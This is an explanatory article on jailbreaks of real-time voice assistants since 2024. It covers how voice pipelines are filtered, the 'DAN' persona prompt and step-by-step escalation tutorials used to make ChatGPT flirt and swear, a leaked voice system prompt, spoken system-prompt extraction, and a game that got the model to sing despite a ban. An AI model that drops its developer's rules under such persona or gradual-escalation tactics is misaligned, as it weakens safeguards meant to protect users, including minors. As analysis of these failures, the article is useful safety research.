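# Public jailbreaks of real-time voice assistants since 2024

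## How real-time voice assistants work and what guards them

A real-time voice mode lets a person hold a live spoken conversation with an AI model, much like a phone call. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok all offer one, and other companies have put similar technology into video game characters and toys. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice or dictation.

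Voice assistant companies forbid some kinds of output, which vary by product but commonly include instructions for crimes, sexual or violent speech, and imitations of real people's voices. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop a model from producing forbidden output, from training to filters. Since 2024, users have talked their way past these safeguards, often within hours or days of a launch, and posted the recordings.

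### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a user's deliberate and successful attempt to make a model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, includes a recording that OpenAI labels a jailbreak. In it, a red teamer (a tester who attacks a product on the company's behalf) gets an early version of the model to attribute a sensitive trait to a speaker. News coverage and social media posts use the term "jailbreak" far more loosely.

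Some apparent jailbreaks are behaviour the developer allows. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify a speaker by voice but to name the source of a famous quotation, so anyone who recites "four score and seven years ago" should get the answer Abraham Lincoln. A clip of that exchange could easily circulate as proof that ChatGPT identifies people by voice. Likewise, a product that ships with a foul-mouthed character is working as intended when the character swears.

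Other clips show a malfunction that no user was trying to cause. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o answered in an imitation of the user's voice. In the example OpenAI published, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like the red teamer's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible voice messages from users who were in noisy places or needed to cough.

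Prompt injection is different again because the user is the victim. A third party plants instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page, and the model follows them. *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests*, an article from the German technology outlet heise, compared a successful injection to remote code execution because the attacker gains the use of whatever the assistant can reach. The article also likened the voice imitation to a prompt injection, on the theory that background noise might have displaced the preset voice. That incident is better described as a malfunction, since nobody would have planted the noise.

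OpenAI keeps the two apart in its own testing, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has separate sections for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The difference matters more for voice than it used to, because ChatGPT's voice mode can now search the web and work through a user's connected apps, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*. (Where an action needs approval, the user has to give it on screen. Spoken approval does not work, so a stray voice in the room can't supply it.)

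A recording alone often can't show which of these happened. Many clips begin after the user has set up the scenario, and clips don't show the developer's rules. ChatGPT's saved transcripts are only a partial help, because OpenAI warns that they are not verbatim and may differ from the conversation where speech overlaps. Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from OpenAI's newest voice models has carried a watermark that OpenAI's public verification tool can detect. The watermark can help show where a clip came from, but the ChatGPT recordings of 2024 predate it.

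### One turn through a cascaded pipeline

The older way to build a voice assistant is the cascaded pipeline, in which one program turns speech into text, a text model writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. ChatGPT's original voice mode worked like this. In May 2024, when many users believed they were already talking to GPT-4o's new voice, the software developer Simon Willison explained in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* (2024) that the app was sending their speech to Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, passing the text to the language model, and giving the reply to a synthesiser called tts-1.

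When a user asks aloud how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door, a transcription model converts the question to text once the user stops talking. The text can lose the speaker's tone and hesitation, which makes the conversation worse but filtering easier. The developer can run the text through a moderation model, a classifier that sorts text into categories such as violence or self-harm, and stop the turn at that point.

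If the sentence passes, it goes to the language model after the system prompt, the developer's written instructions, which may set a character, a tone and a list of forbidden topics. A developer can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, but it is text in the same conversation, so a user can argue with it. During development, the company also trains the model on examples of requests it should decline. This refusal training applies in every conversation, whatever the system prompt contains, but changing it takes another round of training.

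The model now writes its reply as text. The developer can add an output classifier, a separate program that checks the model's output and can cut it off. In a cascaded pipeline, the classifier can check the entire reply before the synthesiser makes a sound. A developer who wants quicker answers may send the reply to the synthesiser one sentence at a time, but then speech can begin before the classifier has checked the whole reply. The synthesiser reads the text in its fixed voice. It receives only text, not the user's audio, so it has no other voice to copy. The app can also end the session at any point.

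A jailbreak of a cascaded voice assistant is, in effect, a text jailbreak spoken instead of typed. The checks slow the assistant's responses, and users noticed. OpenAI itself now describes the responses of its cascaded mode as slow and stilted.

### The same turn through a speech-to-speech model

A speech-to-speech model is a single model that takes in audio and produces audio directly. GPT-4o was the first one OpenAI used in ChatGPT. OpenAI measured its response time to speech at 232 milliseconds at best and 320 on average, about as fast as a person in conversation.

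This model receives the user's question about the neighbour's lock as sound, so a text moderation model has nothing to check unless the developer also transcribes the speech. OpenAI transcribed the user's speech in parallel and ran its existing moderation model on the transcript. If the transcript contained a request for erotic or violent content, the system blocked the reply.

The system prompt still comes first, but it can now contain audio. OpenAI put a sample of the chosen voice in the prompt and trained the model to speak in that voice. Refusal training is harder than before because OpenAI did much of it in text, and the model must now apply it when both the question and the answer are audio.

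Checks on the model's output run while it speaks, not before. OpenAI used two. One transcribed the model's audio and applied the moderation model, which blocked output in certain high-severity categories. The other continuously compared the voice with the chosen preset and cut off the conversation if they did not match. A transcript captures only words. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not designed its measures against erotic and violent speech to cover moans, screams or gunshots, though it had some evidence that GPT-4o refuses requests for sound effects anyway. For the first limited release, it also added filters against music and instructed the model not to sing at all.

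Advanced Voice Mode waited for the user to fall silent before replying, so a pause or a passing noise could end the user's turn too early. GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it takes in audio while it produces audio. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call a tool. It passes harder questions to a separate text model and keeps talking in the meantime. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site, traces the full-duplex design to earlier systems such as Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024.

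According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the voice model has its own safety training, while delegated work reflects the safety training of whichever model does it. The system also checks inputs and outputs during the conversation. It can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on the screen, or end the call.

Since September 2026, other companies have been able to build their own products on GPT-Live-1. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), they can set the agent's tone and style through the system prompt and pair it with a third party's text model. Someone who jailbreaks such a product may have gotten past one company's training, another company's instructions, or both. The model also supplies transcripts and the text of its responses, so developers who want a filter no longer have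 to add a separate transcriber.

### Why live speech is hard to filter

A filter often can't judge a sentence until it ends. In a text chat, the developer can hold back a reply until the filter has checked all of it, or remove it from the screen just after it appears. In a voice conversation, the assistant may have already said a slur, and someone may have recorded it, before a classifier has enough words to flag it and cut off the audio.

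Delaying the audio would let the checks run ahead of it, but a one-second delay would have roughly quadrupled GPT-4o's average response time of 320 milliseconds, and the quick response was much of the reason for building it. If the model generates audio faster than the speaker plays it, the filter gets a head start without any added delay, but only by fractions of a second, while sentences take several seconds to say.

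Microphone input is also messier than typed text. In 2024 OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safety behaviour weakened with poor-quality audio, background noise and echoes, and similarly when someone interrupted the model mid-speech, on purpose or by accident. It said its remedies for these problems were new or still in development. A natural voice mode invites such interruptions. OpenAI also observed that live audio produces more turns than text chat, and that more of them are cut short or malformed.

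False positives are also more disruptive in voice than in text. A text filter that wrongly blocks a request shows the user an apology, whereas a voice filter may end the call. OpenAI conceded that its voice check disconnected more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English. Developers who tune the filters to catch everything will annoy many people who are making harmless requests.

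### What OpenAI reported in August 2024

The GPT-4o system card is the fullest early account of how a large developer guarded a live voice product, though OpenAI has since replaced the system its figures describe. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested the model in four phases from early March to late June 2024. They used the real iPhone app only in the last phase, when 65 of them held spoken conversations in real time, as the public soon would.

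The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| What OpenAI measured | Compared | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | early model / released model | 0.83 / 0.98 |
| Identifies the speaker of a famous quotation | early model / released model | 0.70 / 0.83 |
| Handles questions about a speaker's traits as intended | early model / released model | 0.60 / 0.84 |
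| Avoids unsafe output | text / audio | 0.99 / 1.0 |
| Answers harmless requests instead of refusing | text / audio | 0.89 / 0.91 |
| Voice classifier, English | precision / recall | 0.96 / 1.0 |
| Voice classifier, other languages | precision / recall | 0.95 / 1.0 |

The last two rows are the basis for the card's best-known claim. OpenAI allowed only preset voices, which it had made with voice actors, and wrote that its classifier caught 100% of meaningful deviations from them in internal tests. A recall of 1.0 means that the classifier flagged every deviating clip in the test, and a precision of 0.96 means that about 4% of the clips it flagged had no deviation. The clips included other preset voices, cases where the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human samples. OpenAI chose the examples and ran the test, and "meaningful" may exclude smaller deviations. The classifier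 checks only whose voice comes out, so it would not stop a jailbreak that makes a preset voice say something obscene.

To compare the model's refusals in text and audio, OpenAI had a speech synthesiser read its existing written safety tests to the model, then transcribed the spoken answers and scored the transcripts. Refusals carried over almost perfectly from text to audio. This is good evidence that saying a request aloud isn't enough to get it past the model's safeguards, but weaker evidence about determined users. The synthetic voice had no background noise or cross-talk, and OpenAI cautioned that such input might not represent how people really talk to the product.

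For the GPT-Live card, OpenAI built tests from real conversations that users had agreed to share, deliberately choosing cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled badly. On requests about illicit behaviour, Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.74 and GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97. On a second set, which OpenAI wrote to target difficult edge cases and then converted to speech, Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.63 for illicit behaviour and 0.57 for mental health, while GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 and 0.84. As OpenAI notes, the 0.74 is not a failure rate in daily use, because the test cases were chosen from the old model's mistakes. Still, the results show that Advanced Voice Mode's scores, including its near-perfect ones from 2024, depend heavily on the prompts used.

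### Launches, and the model behind ChatGPT's voice today

- **2023:** ChatGPT gets its first voice mode, the cascaded pipeline that OpenAI later called Standard, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* recounts.
- **Summer 2024:** OpenAI gives Advanced Voice Mode to a small group of paying users, and from 24 September 2024 to paying users generally.
- **August 2024:** Google launches Gemini Live.
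- **February 2025:** xAI adds a voice mode to Grok 3.

In April 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a GPT-4o-era model, which gave its own knowledge cutoff as April 2024, and that many people wrongly assumed the AI they could talk to was the smartest one available. That month OpenAI finished removing GPT-4o from the models ChatGPT customers could select, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but the voice mode kept its old model until GPT-Live arrived on 8 July.

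As of mid-November 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode runs by default on GPT-Live-1.1 for most paying users and on the smaller GPT-Live-1.1 Quip for those on the free and cheapest plans. The rollout began on 15 October (Exame, *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques*, 2026). Since September, voice mode has been able to pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI release notes, 2026). Users can still select Standard or Advanced in the settings until 11 December 2026, when OpenAI will switch everyone to the new system.

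OpenAI's tests found that the versions of its newest model, GPT-Live-1.1, did worse than their predecessors in four areas. *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, on the Russian-language technology site kv.by, lists these as sensitive content, users' mental health, emotional reliance on AI, and cruelty. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, which relies on an analysis by the site i-SCOOP, calls the four declines significant and adds that the version for outside developers improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories.

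## The "DAN" boyfriend in ChatGPT's voice mode, spring 2024

In March 2024, TikTok users, many of them young women, began posting recordings of spoken conversations in which ChatGPT swore, teased them and flirted in a man's voice. They called the character DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", after a jailbreak prompt that Reddit users had been typing into ChatGPT for more than a year. The trend soon spread to Xiaohongshu, a Chinese photo and short-video app, where a vlogger named Lisa Li presented DAN to her followers as a love interest. These conversations used ChatGPT's original voice mode, months before paying users got Advanced Voice Mode.

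### Walker's prompt

A college student studying electrical engineering, who posts on Reddit as walkerspider, wrote the first DAN prompt. Press reports call him only Walker. He told Getahun (*Breaking ChatGPT*, 2023) that he got the idea on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, where many people were making the chatbot play "evil" versions of itself. He wanted a neutral version that ignored the preset restrictions, and he spent about an hour and a half testing the wording.

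The prompt told ChatGPT to role-play another AI without ChatGPT's limits and to stay in character. Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* printed some early results. When Walker asked for the date, ChatGPT replied as itself that it couldn't know, then confidently gave a date and time as DAN. Other Reddit users kept rewriting the prompt. By February 2023, one version had a points system in which DAN started with 35 tokens, lost four each time it broke character, and "died" when they ran out.

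Walker posted his instructions in December 2022. Getahun's interview, published in February 2023, dates the post to December, and ChatGPT had only launched at the end of November 2022. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, dates the breakthrough to 15 December. *Dan's the man*, a BBC report from June 2024 (Zhang, 2024), says he posted them "last December", which would mean December 2023. The mistake probably arose because the report draws on Getahun's interview, which gives the month without a year.

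The corrected date makes DAN look much less like a new exploit. The trick had been public for fifteen months when it appeared on TikTok as a voice, and Getahun had asked OpenAI for comment on it thirteen months earlier.

### The system behind the voice

OpenAI announced voice conversations in OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), a post of 25 September. By December the feature was free for everyone with the app, according to Meng (2024), in *Social Media Digest*, a China Daily column. (Meng also describes DAN as one of ChatGPT's features. OpenAI never offered it as one.)

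Users picked one of five synthetic voices, which HKCERT's *ChatGPT update enables its AI to see, hear, and speak* lists as Juniper, Sky, Cove, Ember and Breeze. DAN's low voice was Cove, according to Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT Voice Chat Dan*, a user-submitted entry that the site had not yet confirmed. Some of Li's viewers noticed that the voice wasn't unique to her DAN. One heard another blogger's DAN and felt it was cheating on Li because the voice was the same, according to a South China Morning Post report carried by Deccan Herald.

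This voice mode was a cascaded pipeline. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* gives its average delay as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, so a clip in which DAN replies instantly has probably had a few seconds edited out. Users didn't get GPT-4o's voice until the summer, so the clips from May and early June also come from the old system.

In one of Li's best-known videos, she takes her phone to a cliff above the sea at sunset and wishes DAN could see the light. DAN answers that it can "see" it through her voice. The language model received only a transcript of her remark, with no image or audio. When she introduced DAN to her mother, it sounded shy and even stammered. The hesitation must have come from the language model's text or from the synthesiser stumbling over the words, because no other part of the system contributed to DAN's speech.

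How users gave ChatGPT the DAN instructions is less clear. Know Your Meme mentions "verbal instructions", which could mean spoken instructions or instructions in words. Huang, in *Could ChatGPT's DAN be the perfect boyfriend?*, describes typing the prompt and then being comforted by ChatGPT's "gentle voice". Sources also disagree on whether Li's conversations were by text or voice. Jiang's South China Morning Post report, *Chinese woman goes viral for falling in love with chatbot*, calls them a text conversation, while Meng says Li's first Xiaohongshu video about DAN documented a voice conversation. Asia Business Daily's *Live-Action Version of the Movie 'Geunyeo'*, a Korean summary of the Post's report, also says Li's mother spoke with DAN aloud. Viewers could hear DAN in the videos, so "text" is most likely a mistake.

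People probably did both. *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025), a New York Times profile of a nursing student who goes by Ayrin, shows how easily the two mix. Ayrin typed a description of the boyfriend she wanted into ChatGPT's personalization settings. She mostly texted with the character, whom she called Leo, but she also talked to him aloud as she fell asleep. On a cascaded system, whether the user types or speaks makes little difference to the jailbreak.

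### What users got it to say

Li, a 30-year-old from Beijing who was living in California, first saw DAN on TikTok and tried it in March. Hours into their first conversation, she asked what it would say if she had a crush on it. DAN swore, called that bold, and reminded her that it was just a program, according to Sixth Tone's *How DAN, ChatGPT’s Rogue Twin, Is Wooing Young Chinese*. Meng quotes a similar early reply, in which DAN told her it was there to chat, not to lead her on.

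That reserve wore off over the next few weeks, and DAN grudgingly admitted that it liked her. It started calling her "little kitten", and when her mother asked it to introduce itself, it said it was little kitten's boyfriend. Jiang quotes a line about running its hands all over her when they finally got together. *This Chinese woman has fallen for an AI chatbot* (Ke, 2024) describes a video from mid-April in which Li asks whether DAN can howl, bark or meow and gets a flirtatious reply with expletives. In a later video, DAN declares that she is officially its own and recites the chorus of a John Legend love song.

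By the strict definition of a jailbreak, only part of the craze qualifies. The BBC's Zhang gives sexually explicit language as an example of what DAN could get past, and Hill reports that OpenAI had trained its models not to respond with erotica. But almost everything that reporters quoted from the videos is milder than that, mostly swearing, innuendo and declarations of affection. None of the coverage cites an OpenAI rule against a chatbot telling someone that it likes her.

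The public clips probably understate what people got in private. Users are unlikely to post their most explicit recordings under their own names, especially on a Chinese platform, since pornography is illegal in China. Ayrin found that with the right prompts she could make Leo sexually explicit in text, and she ignored the orange warnings that appeared during those chats.

Nothing Li said altered the model, so users' talk of "training" DAN was misleading. Each reply depends on the conversation so far and the user's settings, so a long flirtatious history makes another flirtatious reply more likely. Hill's account of Ayrin is good evidence for this, because Ayrin kept losing the history. ChatGPT could take in only about 30,000 words at a time, so each of her conversations lasted roughly a week. The first time she hit the limit, the new Leo kept the outline of the relationship but lost the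 details and turned chaste, and she had to coax him into flirting again. By January 2025 she was on her twentieth version of Leo.

Li seems to have understood the mechanism fairly well. She told Sixth Tone that the process was more like training yourself, because the user has to figure out which instructions work, and that anyone who wanted a wholesome DAN had to ask for one. She was less sure in April, when she said in another interview or post that the experience had made her doubt her earlier belief that a language model couldn't be self-aware.

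Li told the BBC that DAN stopped flirting with her when she said she was 14. At least in that exchange, the persona had loosened the model's language without removing its safeguard for minors. This was a single, self-reported test, and the safeguard worked because she stated an age. A teenager who didn't mention theirs would have given the model nothing to act on, and OpenAI's terms let people use ChatGPT from the age of 13.

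Teenagers were among the users. The Daily Dot's *‘Just sad what digital does to people’* (2024) reported that the investor Justine Moore had written on X that teenage girls were using the DAN prompt in voice mode to make AI boyfriends. The creator in the clip Moore shared was 17 and posted her own DAN tutorials. The article quotes a mild boast from her DAN that real men can't compete with it. It is unclear from the article whether she had ever told ChatGPT her age.

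### Clips, tutorials and view counts

Know Your Meme traces the earliest videos to 20 March 2024, when the TikTok user @stickbugss1 posted several, including one about a nickname, short for "mayonnaise", that DAN had given her. That clip drew 5.7 million views in ten days. On 22 March another user posted a flirtatious exchange that got 2.3 million views. Commenters then asked her to find out whether her DAN knew the girl with the mayonnaise nickname. It said it did, but towards the end of the video she admitted that she had told it to pretend. Anyone who stopped watching halfway could have thought that a single DAN was talking to everybody and remembered them all. The first popular tutorial came from a third account on 25 March and drew over 320,000 views in a week.

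Li did the same on Xiaohongshu with a much larger following. When she introduced DAN, she got nearly 10,000 replies, many from women asking how to make their own. Meng counted 58 DAN videos on her account by 22 May. Sixth Tone reported that she had 821,000 followers. The BBC later reported 943,000, and said more than 230,000 people had followed her since her first post about DAN. Zhang and Lu, in *China's AI Boyfriends*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found tutorials on flirting with ChatGPT pinned to the top of her profiles.

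Her viewers wrote tutorials too. Sixth Tone spoke to a 29-year-old in the tech industry who gave her name as Jenna and had posted training tips on 13 April. In her method, the user first gets DAN to imagine itself as a person, then has it tell a romantic scene as fiction, and then asks it to retell the scene with the two of them in it. Each request is minor on its own, and this gradual approach suits a talking companion better than Walker's prompt, which set out all its rules at the start. Other posts dealt with access to ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in mainland China and which people there need a virtual private network to reach.

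Sixth Tone reported nearly 15 million views for the hashtag #DanMode on Xiaohongshu. Its article is undated, but it mentions Jenna's post of 13 April, and Ke quoted it in May. The BBC put the figure at over 40 million by 10 June. Both figures count views, and far fewer people will have run the jailbreak. Many viewers came for the romance, and Sixth Tone notes that many of Li's followers didn't realise at first that her mysterious friend was a machine.

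The videos also drew in people outside China. Ayrin signed up for ChatGPT in the summer of 2024 after seeing a woman on Instagram ask it to play a neglectful boyfriend. The woman had also posted instructions, with a warning not to go "too spicy" in case the account got banned. Hill doesn't name her, but a link in that part of the article leads to Li's Instagram account.

### What OpenAI did about it

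The reports of OpenAI's response conflict, and they rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Account | When | What OpenAI did | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth Tone | Between mid-April and May 2024 | Banned conversations with DAN for violating its terms of use and usage policies | No source named, no date for the ban |
| Deccan Herald | After the Post's report of 23 May 2024 | Interviewed Li about falling in love with the chatbot | The South China Morning Post's report |
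| Zhang | 14 June 2024 | Made no public comment on DAN and did not answer the BBC's question about its safeguards | The BBC's own inquiry |
| Zhang and Lu | After August 2024 | Tightened its policies because of Li's interviews, which changed the personality of users' DANs | Claims by users on Chinese social media |
| Hill | January 2025 | Told the chatbot not to engage in erotic behaviour, and acknowledged that users can subvert this | An OpenAI spokeswoman |

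Sixth Tone and the BBC can both be right. OpenAI could have enforced its existing terms against individual conversations or accounts without ever mentioning DAN in public. The wording Sixth Tone cites, about violations of terms of use and usage policies, sounds like a notice users would see in the app. If so, the "ban" was ordinary moderation that also affected DAN users, who, according to Sixth Tone, responded by using subtler language. This evidence isn't enough to show that OpenAI took a special measure against DAN.

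Ayrin's experience fits the ordinary explanation. She worried that the orange warnings meant she would lose her account, until she found a Reddit community of more than 50,000 people who shared methods for getting ChatGPT to talk dirty. Members said that OpenAI only banned people after red warnings and an email, and that sexualised discussion of minors was the usual cause. These are the impressions of users who couldn't see how the system worked, but they match Li's test, in which the flirting ended when she gave a child's age.

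Zhang and Lu don't endorse the theory that Li's fame caused the DANs' personalities to change, and there are more ordinary explanations. Every DAN lost its history when a conversation grew too long. OpenAI also added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024, around the time that foreign media picked up Li's story, and a new model will play the same character differently. Users could easily have interpreted either change as a crackdown.

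### Safety failure or unmet demand

One argument for calling DAN a safety failure is that OpenAI had had well over a year to train its models against one of the best-known jailbreak prompts in the world, yet people with no technical background were still using it to change how ChatGPT behaved, with help from a short video. Hong Shen, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, also raised a privacy concern with the BBC. Many chatbots learn from their users' conversations, so a model might memorise something a user confides to a boyfriend persona and later leak it to a stranger.

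But the name DAN may have mattered little by then. Ayrin created her boyfriend with a few lines in the settings, without an alter ego or instructions to break rules. Zhang and Lu remark that asking ChatGPT to pretend to be your girlfriend is enough to start the same kind of role-play. Huang calls DAN "merely a prompt" that can have any name you like. None of these accounts compares the same conversation with and without the DAN instructions, so it's hard to say how much of the flirting required a jailbreak rather than a simple request.

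The women mostly wanted tame things from DAN. Minrui Xie, a 24-year-old student in Hebei province, was spending at least two hours a day with it and had written 19 chapters of a love story with it. A student in Qingdao had turned hers into a successful, gentle chief executive who respects women. Companies were already selling romance characters like these. Glow, a companion app from the Shanghai firm MiniMax, gained close to five million users within four months of its release in 2022, before China's app stores removed it. AlienChat, another companion app, shut down in April 2024, just as DAN was becoming popular on Xiaohongshu, though nobody has shown that its users moved to DAN.

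OpenAI was itself moving towards the same product. The month Li's videos reached the foreign press, it demonstrated a chatty version of ChatGPT that responded flirtatiously to certain prompts, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her", apparently a reference to the film in which a man falls in love with his AI assistant. OpenAI also said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow "not safe for work" material. Giada Pistilli, the principal ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Hill that companies struggle to prevent erotic role-play because they can't foresee every scenario, and that allowing it is an excellent way to keep people hooked. A company that benefits from such role-play has less reason to fix the problem quickly than one whose chatbot is giving out weapons instructions.

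Unmet demand explains more of the episode than broken safeguards do. Most of what DAN said in public would have been unremarkable on an app that advertised AI boyfriends. The serious gap was age. ChatGPT offered no boyfriend mode, so it had no age check for one, and Li's safeguard worked only if minors were honest about their age. People still wanted AI boyfriends after the DAN name faded. When OpenAI later changed ChatGPT's model on the day before Valentine's Day, the new one stopped saying "I love you", and O'Farrell's *Saving My AI Boyfriend* calls the result a "mass AI breakup".

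Since 15 July 2026, Chinese rules for AI companion services have restricted emotionally manipulative AI and forbidden services that aim to replace social interaction. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion services in response. In *‘I still miss him’*, Fu (2026) interviewed a 24-year-old who lost an AI boyfriend after two years and about 700,000 words of messages.

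## ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode in its first weeks, 2024

OpenAI began rolling out Advanced Voice Mode to paying subscribers on 24 September 2024. The model refused requests to sing, but by that weekend a software engineer named AJ Smith had a video of himself and ChatGPT performing the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby". The "DAN" boyfriend personas that users had created that spring ran on a system that read text aloud, so users could only push them into saying forbidden words. GPT-4o produced the sound itself, so OpenAI also had to enforce rules about singing, sound effects and imitation.

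Smith's duet of a Beatles song harmed nobody, but it matters because he used his real name and explained to a reporter what he had done, which few people who post such clips do.

### The rule and the refusal

Many subscribers expected Advanced Voice Mode to perform. WVXU (2024), a public radio station in Cincinnati, played clips from OpenAI's May demonstration, in which the voice laughed, teased a man about his upcoming job interview at OpenAI and advised him to run a hand through his hair. In Digitpatrox's *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*, a reviewer who remembered the demonstration voice singing asked the released version for a lullaby. ChatGPT answered, "I can't sing or hum." When the reviewer asked for an opera or a rhyme, it said, "I can't produce music." The reviewer couldn't see why OpenAI had removed singing.

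In its August system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI treated singing as a risk of generating copyrighted content. For that reason, it added music filters and instructed the model not to sing during the limited alpha, a small test over the summer. It also trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material and adapted some of its text filters to audio conversations. The card covers only the alpha, but the refusals to sing in September suggest that OpenAI kept the instruction for the full release.

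More direct evidence appeared on 25 September, when an X user called Pliny the Liberator, who posts jailbreaks of AI models, published what they said was the system prompt of the new voice mode. According to King of Computer Media's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode system prompt allegedly leaked* (2024), an article on a Taiwanese technology site, the post came with clips of ChatGPT reciting the text. Much of it concerned manner. ChatGPT should sound warm, lively and friendly, and should not apologise too much. It also contained a few prohibitions:

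- no singing or humming
- no imitating a public figure's voice, even if the user asks
- no identifying the speaker in a recording (ChatGPT should say it doesn't know)

Another line instructed the model to act like a human but remember that it isn't one. King of Computer Media wondered whether OpenAI was hiding signs of consciousness. A more ordinary explanation is that a voice that laughs and chats could easily start claiming human experiences, and OpenAI wanted to prevent that.

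The leak may not have been genuine, since a model asked to recite its instructions can make some of them up, as Pliny acknowledged in the post. Pliny said they had got the same text in several new conversations using different techniques. King of Computer Media found this persuasive because, it argued, ChatGPT can't carry information from one conversation to another. But ChatGPT did have a memory feature, which some users found had saved details about them without their noticing. Getting the same text repeatedly also doesn't rule out an error that the model makes every time.

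The ban on singing was very probably real, even if Pliny's copy got other lines wrong or missed some. The better evidence for it comes from outside the leak. OpenAI had said in August that it instructed the model not to sing and trained it not to identify speakers by voice. The assistant also told the Digitpatrox reviewer "I can't sing or hum", using the same two verbs as the leaked rule.

People had been getting voice assistants to recite their instructions for months. In June 2024, staff at SplxAI, an AI security company, used spoken requests to get ChatGPT's earlier voice mode to read out its system prompt. SplxAI's *Voice Prompt Injection on OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2024) includes the transcript and describes the attack as easy. That voice mode was a cascaded pipeline in which the language model received only text, so typing the same requests would probably have worked too.

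SplxAI warned that leaked prompts can expose business logic and confidential data, such as a hiring system's criteria for choosing candidates. As far as anyone has seen, ChatGPT's voice prompt contained nothing so sensitive, but it did give jailbreakers a list of things to try.

### How a guessing game led to a duet

Smith, an AI architect at S&P Global, told Ars Technica how the duet came about (quoted in Futurism, 2024). "I just said we'd play a game," he said. He would play the four chords that many pop songs share, and ChatGPT would shout out songs for him to sing over them. As they went back and forth, ChatGPT shouted the words along with him and eventually began to "sing along". Smith said the game had already been a unique experience and that the singing "took it to the next level".

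The model refused to sing a lullaby for the reviewer but sang with Smith, most likely because they asked in different ways. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to turn down certain requests. "Sing me a lullaby" closely resembles those requests and directly conflicts with the written rule. Smith's game of naming songs that fit four chords is music trivia, which no rule forbids, so the model starts the game.

After that, each reply only had to be slightly more musical than the last. ChatGPT named a song, then shouted some of its words, then shouted them in time with the chords. Smith never had to openly ask it to sing. Jenna's tutorial for flirting with DAN also used small steps, but she had planned hers in advance.

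The written ban on singing was also only a few words at the start of the conversation, while the game kept adding minutes of chords, lyrics and Smith's own singing. The ban was still there, but eventually nearly everything else in the conversation suggested a musical reply.

Shouting words in rhythm is already close to singing, and GPT-4o's design made the remaining step easier. In a cascaded pipeline, the synthesiser would have read the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby" in its speaking voice, however musical the conversation had become. GPT-4o generates speech and song with the same neural network, so OpenAI had no separate singing function to switch off. The model may also have picked up the melody from Smith, much as it had occasionally imitated a user's voice during OpenAI's tests.

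A user in *Advanced Voice Mode Limited*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, described a change like the one in the duet, where repetition turned a spoken stand-in into the sound itself. To amuse his wife, he had ChatGPT tell innocent stories with beeps placed to make them sound rude. At first it said the word "beep", but after a few times it produced an actual tone. Nobody checked his story.

The music filter didn't depend on the model following instructions, so it should have been a backstop, but it evidently didn't stop the duet. OpenAI published precision and recall for its voice classifier but no figures for its music filters, so it's hard to know whether this was a rare miss. A filter built to catch recorded music might well miss a single unaccompanied voice that is half singing and half shouting.

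Elaborate jailbreak prompts could be less effective than a game. *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024) reports that well-known text jailbreaks, when converted to speech, mostly got a short refusal, even when the attached question was a simple sum.

### Whether Smith jailbroke anything

Futurism treated the duet as a trick, writing that Smith had "managed to get around those rules". The duet did break a rule, but a jailbreak also has to be deliberate, and in the game as Smith described it, he would sing and ChatGPT would shout. The leaked prompt was already public, so he may have known about the ban and hoped for a duet all along, but nothing in the quoted interview shows that.

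By Smith's own account, the duet looks more like a malfunction he enjoyed than a jailbreak. Someone who read about the game and then played it to make ChatGPT sing would be jailbreaking it, even with the same words and the same result. Listeners usually can't tell intent from a recording, so Smith's explanation is useful.

"Prompt injection" fits even less well, because SplxAI's staff were talking to ChatGPT in their own session. No third party planted instructions, and no user was the victim. SplxAI used the phrase for its own work in June, and some people apply it to any input that gets a model to disregard its developer's instructions. That broader usage has some logic, since the developer's rules and the user's words reach the model in one stream with no reliable barrier between them. But it hides who is at risk, because it also covers attacks in which a third party targets the user.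 Smith didn't even give the model an instruction that contradicted OpenAI's.

### Pliny's "WAP" and other recordings

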